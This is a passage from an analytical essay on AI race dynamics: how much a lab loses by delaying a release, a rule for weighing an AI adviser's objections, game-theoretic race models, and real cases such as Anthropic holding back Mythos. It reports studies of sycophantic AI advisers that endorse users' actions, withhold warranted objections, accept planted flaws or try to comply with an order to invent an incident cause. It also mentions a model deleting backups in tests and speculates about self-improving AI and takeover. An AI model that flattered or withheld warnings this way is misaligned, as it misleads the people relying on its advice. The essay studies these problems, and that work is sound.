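The second conclusion fits the record of the commercial contest better. OpenAI lost the lead five times between February 2024 and June 2026, and regained it within 16 to 84 days after each of the first four losses. Anthropic and Google caught up even after GPT-4 had led for almost a year. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In such a market, a company that is three weeks late may miss a round of releases and still be able to compete. But OpenAI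 regained its lead by continuing to release models quickly, so we can't infer from its record how a company that stopped often would have fared. The index also doesn't measure revenue, and a company that is always a month behind might find it harder to raise money for its next model.

Short leads can matter more outside the market. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes a similar case for the American lead over China, which it puts at about seven months. Such a lead only has to last long enough to repair the most important systems. A developer that stops for six weeks may use up part of that time, unless it lets defenders use the model while the public waits.

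### Would self-improving AI leave only one prize?

The market record would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development. A company with better AI would then do research faster and build still better AI, until its rivals had no hope of catching up. A market that seemed to have many rounds would be a race with one prize, won by whoever was ahead when the process took off. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* connects such a loop with the value of a short-term advantage in computing power. It notes that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has in total.

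The argument needs more than AI that helps with research. Suppose a leader's abilities, on some suitable scale, double every four months, and a rival follows the same path one month behind. Although growth is exponential, the leader stays about 1.2 times as capable as the rival and one month ahead.

Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last: four months, then two, then one. After four months the leader is again 1.2 times as capable. After seven months it is twice as capable, and three weeks later nearly five times. The lead is still one month, but it is now decisive. In practice something would stop the doublings, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, and much depends on how soon. The argument therefore holds only if progress keeps accelerating and the leader's discoveries don't leak to its rivals faster than it makes new ones. If rivals can copy its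 methods or buy access to its models, they speed up too.

The evidence on acceleration is mixed. Globaia reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. A single doubling would let a company pull away from rivals without the same tools, but the argument depends on repeated acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against a takeoff so far, because nobody knows whether a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down.

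The evidence on whether leaders are starting to pull away is mixed. On Epoch's index, the average lag of open models grew slightly, from three months in the years up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In cyber skills, their lag shrank from between six and ten months to between four and seven, according to AISI's figures in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Among the leading companies, a rival passed GPT-5.5 Pro in 47 days, the shortest of the four leads measured above. A company might still be keeping a much better model for its own research, and comparisons of released models would miss that lead.

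## Deciding whether an objection is worth the delay

Once a company has a rough figure for the cost of a delay, it can compare that figure with what heeding the objection would save. Heeding pays when

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{objection}) \times s \times L > C$$

The first term is the chance that the plan is seriously flawed, given that the adviser has objected. The share of the loss that heeding the objection would prevent on average is *s*, the loss the company itself would bear if it went ahead with a flawed plan (including damage to its reputation) is *L*, and the cost of the delay is *C*.

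Suppose releasing a flawed model would cost a company $2 billion, repairs would prevent three quarters of that loss, and waiting for the repairs would cost $300 million. Before subtracting the cost of the delay, waiting saves $1.5 billion if the objection is right and nothing if it is wrong. The company should therefore wait if the objection has more than a one in five chance of being right. This means it can make sense to act on an objection that is probably wrong, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings even though most alarms are false.

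### How often an objection is right

Suppose that 5% of the company's plans are seriously flawed, and that the adviser objects to 80% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones. It is tempting to conclude that its objections are right 80% of the time. But out of 1,000 plans, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The adviser objects to 40 of the flawed plans and 95 of the sound ones, so only 40 of its 135 objections are right, or about 30%. Bayes' rule puts the same count into a formula:

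$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.296$$

Heeding an objection is then worth 0.296 × 0.75 × $2 billion, or about $444 million. That is more than the $300 million cost of the delay, so the company should wait.

Now suppose the adviser instead objects to 30% of the sound plans. In every 1,000 plans, it still catches 40 flawed ones but also raises 285 false alarms. Only about 12% of its objections are right, so heeding one is worth about $185 million, and the company should go ahead. With these figures, heeding objections is no longer worth the delay once the adviser objects to more than about 17% of sound plans.

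The value of an objection also depends on which plans the company submits, as the table shows.

| Share of plans that are flawed | Value of heeding if 10% of sound plans draw an objection | Value of heeding if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $112 million | $39 million |
| 5% | $444 million | $185 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $600 million |

A company could sensibly ignore even the better adviser on routine updates, yet heed the nervous one on its riskiest releases.

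The company can also look for more evidence before deciding. The one-day test described earlier catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly fails 20% of sound ones. If the better adviser objects to a model and the model then fails this test, the chance that it is flawed rises from 30% to 63%, and heeding the objection is worth about $940 million. If it passes, the chance falls to under 10%, and heeding the objection is worth about $140 million. One day of testing could save the company four weeks of unnecessary repairs. This is a good reason to want advisers to explain their objections rather than just show a red light. If an adviser reports that "the model deleted backups in these tests," the engineers have something to check by the afternoon.

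### Losses that fall on outsiders

In these calculations the company bears the whole $2 billion. Suppose instead half of it falls on people who have no contract with the company and no way to make it pay, such as patients whose hospital loses their records. With the better adviser, heeding the objection is still worth $444 million in total, but only $222 million goes to the company. The delay costs the company $300 million, so it does better to ignore the objection, even though heeding it would be better for society as a whole.

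An adviser might change the company's mind if it were much more accurate. Its objection now needs a 40% chance of being right, so it can object to no more than about 6% of sound plans. If an objection has a 35% chance of being right, an adviser that counts everyone's losses will recommend waiting, and one that counts only its principal's losses will recommend going ahead, even if they agree on the facts.

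The gap may be wider than this, because rivals gain some of what the company loses from a delay. If $200 million of the $300 million is profit that a rival would earn instead, society loses only $100 million by waiting. But the company's figure also leaves out the loss to customers who have to wait for a model worth more to them than its price.

### How good AI advisers are at seeing trouble coming

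An objection contains a forecast, such as that the model will wipe some customer's records if the company releases it on Monday. The best evidence on the accuracy of AI advisers therefore comes from forecasting contests, where AI has improved quickly. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the leading models were still behind superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records, though perhaps level with the average user of a forecasting site. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus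 Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

Human forecasters dispute the claim of parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of analyses by Metaculus, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that professionals still led individual bots in May 2026. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournament results are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

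On some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none reliably beat it. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Companies have no such market price for most of their own plans.

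An adviser is useful if its objections are right often enough to justify the delay, even if it can't beat superforecasters. The more serious problem is that tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, while an objection is about what will happen *if* the company goes ahead, compared with what will happen if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there expected it to improve gradually as models get smarter, but thought it was still behind the top superforecasters, and they would not guess how it compared with the average smart person. An adviser might correctly predict that a launch will go badly, which is the first term in the break-even rule, but get *s* wrong because it doesn't notice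 that the launch would go just as badly after four weeks of repairs.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied a task closer to business decisions in their draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked AI models which project in each pair would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best of the human judges, who included 346 managers and three trained investors. But the managers were judging strangers' projects from the same descriptions the models saw, whereas a chief executive knows a great deal about her own plan that isn't in the description. Predicting a product's popularity also differs from finding a hidden fault in it, and a ranking gives no probability to put into the rule.

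When AI does give probabilities, they can be badly wrong. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than someone who knew only how often such events happen. If an adviser puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30% but the true chance is 15%, heeding its objection is worth about $220 million instead of $444 million, and the company should go ahead.

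### What entrepreneurs did with AI advice

Good forecasts still have to lead to good decisions. The most direct evidence on whether AI advice makes businesses more successful comes from a field experiment in Kenya by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave randomly chosen small-business owners an AI assistant built on GPT-4 and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners who did not get it. The experiment included 640 entrepreneurs and lasted five months, according to an earlier version of the paper.

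The latest version finds no detectable effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the assistant was offering suggestions rather than objecting to plans, so the percentages may not apply to objections from newer models. But the pattern suggests that the value of advice depends on the recipient as well as the adviser's accuracy. The same list of objections could help one company and hurt another if the first is better at telling which to heed. The businesses that seem to need advice most may also be the least able to tell which advice is good.

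### Advisers that flatter

A flattering adviser holds back objections it should make. Suppose our better adviser starts withholding half of its objections, good and bad alike. It now objects to 40% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones. The remaining objections are still right about 30% of the time, so under the rule the company should still heed them, and it may not notice that anything has changed. But out of every 1,000 plans, 30 flawed ones now draw no objection, up from 10. The chance that a plan with no objection is flawed rises from 1.2% to 3.2%.

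AI models often flatter the people they advise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. When the models read posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they took the writer's side 51% of the time. In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who talked to the more flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

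Participants trusted the flattering models more and rated their answers more highly. The study covered quarrels between friends and relatives, not product launches, but a company that buys whichever adviser its executives like best may well end up with a flatterer.

In a small test reported in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu gave four models three business plans with planted flaws. One plan described 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide. Another required half of a company's bottle customers to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. The third included an instruction to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report. Of the 12 responses, six clearly challenged the flaw, five accepted it, and one pointed it out but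 tried to comply anyway.

Three of the four models challenged the order to lie, but only one questioned the target of 100 users. The test used only one plan of each kind, so it can't show which model makes the best adviser. The results suggest, though, that a model's refusal to help with fraud is a poor guide to whether it will question a foolish target, which is much closer to what most advisers would have to do.

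Flattery can also be hard to spot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms other than open agreement, including leaving out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, and abandoning a correct position when the user pushes back without a new argument. In legal consultations, according to *DLawBench* (2026), models often accept the client's version of events without checking it and build a professional-looking case on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that a model asked for practical recommendations may drop the doubts about cause and effect that a responsible adviser would mention. So an executive who argues an adviser out of its objection has learned something only if her argument was new and good.

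### Ruinous losses

The rule weighs average gains against average losses, but a company that goes bankrupt can't recover its losses through later gains. Suppose bankruptcy would cost a company's owners $5 billion, and delaying for repairs would cost $300 million but remove a 2% chance of bankruptcy. By the rule, avoiding that risk is worth only $100 million, so the company should go ahead without the repairs. But after 35 such decisions, it is more likely than not to have gone bankrupt. Investors with shares in a hundred such companies might accept those odds, but the company's staff have only one employer, and a state that takes similar risks with its own survival can't spread them as investors can.

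One remedy is to limit the chance of ruin first, say to one in 1,000 per plan, and apply the rule only to plans within that limit. But in a race with a single prize, waiting can be ruinous too, so the limit has to cover the risk of ruin from delay as well as from the plan itself.

Bankruptcy also distorts the rule by capping a company's losses, so a company with less left to lose has less reason to be careful. A company worth $1 billion can't lose $2 billion, and its creditors and victims bear the rest. In the first example, this cap would cut the value of heeding the objection from $444 million to $222 million, and the company would go ahead.

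### Unknown probabilities

Ozturk Birim and her colleagues distinguish risk, where one can estimate the probabilities, from ambiguity, where one can't. The first model of a new kind is a case of ambiguity, since nobody has a record of 1,000 similar plans. If the engineers can say only that the objection has a 10% to 40% chance of being right, heeding it is worth between $150 million and $600 million, and the rule doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

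Some decision theorists would then choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss relative to the other. If the true chance is 10%, waiting is worse than going ahead by $150 million. If it is 40%, going ahead is worse than waiting by $300 million, so this rule favors waiting. With a range of 5% to 30%, the same rule favors going ahead, which means that whoever sets the range largely makes the decision.

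Experience should narrow the range, but acting on an objection removes some of the evidence about whether it was right. If a company repairs every plan that draws an objection and the repaired plans all succeed, it can't tell whether the objections were often right or never right. It could keep testing the unrepaired versions in private, or test the adviser on old plans whose results it already knows. The second method is less reliable than it sounds because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, a model may have learned the results in training and can't convincingly simulate not knowing them.

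### When rivals share an adviser

Suppose ten rivals are about to release models with the same serious flaw, and each consults an adviser that misses such flaws 20% of the time. On average, two companies will get no warning whether the ten use separate advisers or share one, so each company's own calculation is the same. But if separate advisers make independent mistakes, the chance that none of the ten gets a warning is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same adviser and it makes the same mistake for each of them, that chance is one in five. When no company is warned, customers may have no sound product to switch to.

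If the adviser wrongly objects to all ten plans and every company heeds it, they all lose a month, but none falls behind the others. A company that assumed its rivals would keep going will have overestimated how far the delay would set it back. But any company that realizes what is happening can gain by going ahead alone.

Using different models might reduce shared mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bot makers who combine models from several companies and add xAI's Grok because its errors differ from the others'. But when Csaszar and colleagues combined forecasts, the combined forecasts did no better than the best single model. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that every model makes.

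Forecasts about AI may contain such a mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts think this is one large error affecting many related questions, rather than a lasting defect. If a company racing to build a frontier model consults an adviser that underestimates progress, the adviser may overestimate how long rivals will take, which makes waiting seem less harmful than it is. It may also underestimate what the company's own model can do, and so fail to object when it should.

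## When rivals' speed drives out caution: models and experiments

The calculations so far assumed that a rival's pace does not depend on what the company does. In a race to the bottom, each cuts its testing because the other does. Game theorists call the point where this stops an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In models of the AI race, the equilibrium shows how much caution would remain.

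### Cutting corners to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Nobody builds a second one, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

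A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them face the same choice, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

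$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu} \times s e = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 1, dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability. Two bitter enemies then choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five enemies, the chance rises to 80%, because a team that expects to win only a fifth of the time bears less of the risk it adds. With µ = 2, capability counts for more, and two enemies take every precaution.

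The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, including the cases where teams know more.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. When teams also know one another's capabilities, a leader whose capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two, which reduces safety.

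Adding teams makes the race safer only if capability matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Public rankings of AI models have since moved the contest toward the condition in which teams know each other's capabilities. In this model, an adviser that tells a team how close its rivals are could increase the danger, even if everything it says is true.

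But in a newer model, secrecy can be dangerous too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The two models' results may differ because teams in the older one choose only once. Firms that interact repeatedly can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it.

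The most capable team wins in all three columns of the table, just as it would if every team took every precaution. Cutting corners therefore doesn't change who wins, but it makes a disaster more likely for everyone. These cases show the effect of competitive pressure alone, because no team loses its place by being more careful than the others.

### Copying whoever earns more

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careful players lose to careless ones. Players from a large population race each other in pairs, and those who earn less tend to copy those who earn more. A safe player advances one step per round and pays for precautions. An unsafe player skips them and moves *k* times as fast, but has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Both earn a little each round, and the first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which they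 split if they finish together.

In one of the paper's examples, the race takes 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. The players share 4 units of income per round, precautions cost 1, and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast. In each round, an unsafe player has a 50% chance of being caught and earning no income for that round. The table gives each player's average earnings per round at the paper's two risk levels and at a lower one.

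| Risk of disaster (*q*) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61 | 121 | 2 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 60 | 2 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 2 |

When the risk of disaster is 60%, two safe players earn 51 each and two unsafe players only 31. But a player who switches to unsafe play against a safe opponent earns 60, and the opponent is left with 2. Others copy the winner, and unsafe play spreads until everyone earns 31. At 90%, players no longer gain by switching, and safe play spreads without help. At 20%, everyone does better by being unsafe, because they get the prize sooner and disasters are fairly rare.

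When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, everyone is better off safe if *q* > 1 − 1/*k*, but safe play spreads unaided only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{3k}$$

The 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe player and half of it against another unsafe player, for a total of three halves. A safe player wins half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. With *k* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and between them the players end up unsafe even though they would all do better if everyone were safe. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

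Some players in the model start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This doesn't help them in a short race, because an unsafe opponent's early lead is enough to win the prize. In a race of a million steps, the prize hardly matters, and a player who loses one round before responding loses very little. With the same income and costs but no chance of being caught, these players can compete with unsafe ones once the risk passes 25%. Between 25% and 50%, however, everyone would earn more by being unsafe, so a long race can produce too much caution. How much a company loses by heeding its cautious adviser depends largely on whether it lives on yearly income or is betting everything on one prize.

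In this model, players can meet any opponent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed them on networks where each competes only with its neighbors. Hardly anything changed when everyone had the same number of neighbors. When a few players had very many, unsafe play became much less common in short races, and the best-connected players leaned toward safety. When those players were made to always play safe, many others did too. But the benefit nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbors, so it seems to depend on well-connected players earning more. The leading AI developers are few and nearly all compete with each other, which is closer to the original model.

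### What people did in a race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

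From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. Winners could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and still chose it 56% of the time in each of the 60% and 90% groups.

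Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than players in the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference.

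The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing it roughly doubled. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later.

The finding in the title, that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, has weaker support. In the fullest analysis, after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each further step behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, against a threshold of 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Over whole races, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is the faster move. The findings about falling behind and about the rival's last move both came from analyses that the researchers had not planned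 in advance, and neither establishes cause and effect.

The rules also made coming second unusually attractive, because only winners risked losing their earnings, whereas a real company can ruin itself with a careless product and still lose the race. In the 90% group, a player who started Safe and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would stay half a step behind and expect about 17 units without any risk, compared with only 7 for choosing Unsafe from the start.

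The experiment gives some support to the idea that haste spreads from player to player, at least among strangers playing for a few pounds. But people were less consistent in copying higher earners than the players in the earlier model. A player in that model copies someone who earns 50 units more about 99% of the time, compared with 62% in the version that best fits the experiment. Language models may behave differently again. When they played this kind of race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), their strategies were more extreme than people's.

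### From a model to a market

No player goes out of business in any of these races. Han and colleagues write about selection, but their players change by imitating others, which is a kind of pressure. The same equations could describe hasty companies replacing cautious ones, but only if companies differ in caution for a long time, the difference affects which of them survive, and conditions stay stable long enough for selection to work.

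Alchian's travelers from Chicago meet the first requirement because they never change roads. Companies do change, and in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) the economist Sidney Winter raised this as an objection to Alchian's argument. Selection can favor a way of acting only if firms keep acting that way. If a company heeds its adviser in March and overrules it in June, its growth in July doesn't select for either caution or haste. Competition could still weed out companies with a fixed habit of listening, such as those whose rules require an answer to every objection before a release.

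Edith Penrose had raised a different objection in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), that firms, unlike animals, can deliberately change their environment. A cautious company that is falling behind can look for customers who care about safety, or press for rules that also bind its rivals.

Caution also affects a company's survival less than it does in the models. There, the loser of a short race gets almost nothing, but real companies can survive on modest profits. When only half a dozen companies compete, a single lucky discovery or a chip shortage can matter more to survival than years of careful or careless decisions.

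The link would be much stronger if being first brought lasting control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite writers who think the first state to build an AI far more capable than people could take over the world, and others who think spies would soon wipe out any such advantage. If the latter are right, a state that came second would still have time to recover.

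Selection can also be very slow. Suppose cautious companies make up half of an industry and grow by 8% a year, while hasty ones grow by 10%. It would take 120 years for the cautious companies' share to fall to a tenth. If the cautious companies double in size every year while the hasty ones triple, it would take less than six years. A young industry can grow that fast for a while, so selection against caution is more plausible in AI than in most industries. But the cautious companies would have to stay cautious and the hasty ones hasty for all that time, through several generations of models and perhaps several changes of chief executive.

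### When advice also saves time

In all of these models, safety precautions are only a disadvantage in the race, lowering a team's score in one model and slowing it down in the others. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that teams may need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world.

An adviser could likewise make a company faster by catching errors before they grow. Suppose a hasty team has to redo a share *h* of its work because of errors that an adviser would have caught. Its real speed is then *k*(1 − *h*) instead of *k*. In the short race, ignoring the small income along the way, a hasty team that meets a careful one earns on average per round

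$$(1-q) \times k(1-h) \times \frac{B}{W} \quad \text{if } k(1-h) > 1$$

and nothing if *k*(1 − *h*) is less than 1, because the careful team then finishes first. The next table uses the same prize and speeds as before, with a 60% risk of disaster. Two careful teams earn 50 each.

| Work the hasty team must redo | Its real speed | Hasty team against a careful one | Careful team against a hasty one | Both hasty |
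|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 48 | 0 | 24 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

If hasty teams have to redo 20% of their work, a company no longer gains by being the only one to stop following good advice, since it would earn 48 instead of 50. An industry where every company follows good advice could therefore stay that way, but so would one where none do, because the first company to start would earn nothing. If companies sometimes change strategy at random, haste still spreads more easily than caution unless the risk of disaster is above 72%.

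Once hasty teams have to redo more than a third of their work, careful teams win at any level of risk. A hasty team that could do a careful team's twelve months of work in eight would pass that threshold if it needed more than four extra months to fix its errors. That is a lot of rework, but it could happen with a complicated product.

The sudden change at one third occurs because the teams are equally able and the faster one always wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams differ in capability, even a partial saving helps. If good advice recovers half the ground a team loses to precautions, the team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. Cutting corners then gains it only half as much, and the safety level doubles to 2µ/(*en*). With µ = 1 and teams that don't know anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero for two bitter enemies, and from 80% to 60% for five.

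These savings depend on the adviser's accuracy, and heeding one that objects at random could make a company even slower than the models assume.

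## What happened to AI developers that held back

In the race models, the modeler chooses how much caution slows a team. Between 2022 and 2026, several AI developers held back a finished model or stopped training one while rivals carried on, so we can look at what they actually lost.

Measuring the penalty from a real delay requires knowing how long it lasted, from the day the company could have gone ahead to the day it did. It also requires knowing why the company waited, because a company that says it is being careful may just be short of chips. The company then has to be compared, usually with rivals over the same weeks, on capability rank, revenue, users and staff for long enough to see an effect.

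A company's growth figures after a pause are misleading without a comparison to rivals that never paused. Suppose the company's growth falls from 60% a quarter to 40%, while its rivals' growth falls from 50% to 40%. A market-wide slowdown probably accounts for ten points of the company's 20-point drop.

Most of the decisions below followed a security breach or a review by people inside the company, not an AI adviser's objection. They are evidence about what a developer loses by heeding an objection, but not about how long it takes to consult an AI adviser or how often its objections would be right.

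### The chatbots that stayed indoors in 2022

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that December that Google had much more reputation to lose than a start-up. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT.

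Anthropic had also trained an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, and kept it for safety research. It released Claude a week before Google released Bard, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Neither case isolates the effect of caution. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because it earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might have damaged. Once it fell behind, it hurried to catch up. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard included a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The loss was a result of haste, though Google might have hurried less if it had released a chatbot earlier.

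OpenAI's product gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, and GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index for almost a year. But the companies that had held back recovered. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that on November 22, 2026, Google's models held the top three places in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between answers from competing models. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

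Google and Anthropic were therefore able to survive losing first place in 2022. Google could fund its recovery from search profits, and Anthropic found investors. But a start-up that held back and then ran out of money wouldn't appear on a list of today's leading developers, just as early studies of first movers left out failed pioneers. Decisions about chips, staff and products over the four years since may also explain much more of the recovery than anything that happened in 2022.

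### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyberdefense could use them. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he was replying to a critic and listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. He therefore had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

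Outsiders can at least confirm that Anthropic had a model to hold back. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* describes a leak that revealed the unreleased model and Anthropic's belief that it was a step change in cyber abilities. The end of the delay is harder to date. In June, on the seventh day of a halt in the deployment of Fable, another new Anthropic model, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the halt was slightly less likely than not to end by July 1.

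The size of Amodei's estimate is plausible. Rivals took 47 to 126 days to pass the OpenAI models whose leads we measured earlier, so a delay of about 120 days would use up nearly all of the longest lead. But Anthropic delayed only the release, so it could use Mythos for its own research throughout, while rivals had no public model to study or copy.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this second effect may be large. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies hold back their releases, their followers have less to learn from and may slow down too. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos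 and four months after its general release. If GLM-5.3's developer learned mainly from released models, holding Mythos back may have slowed that developer too.

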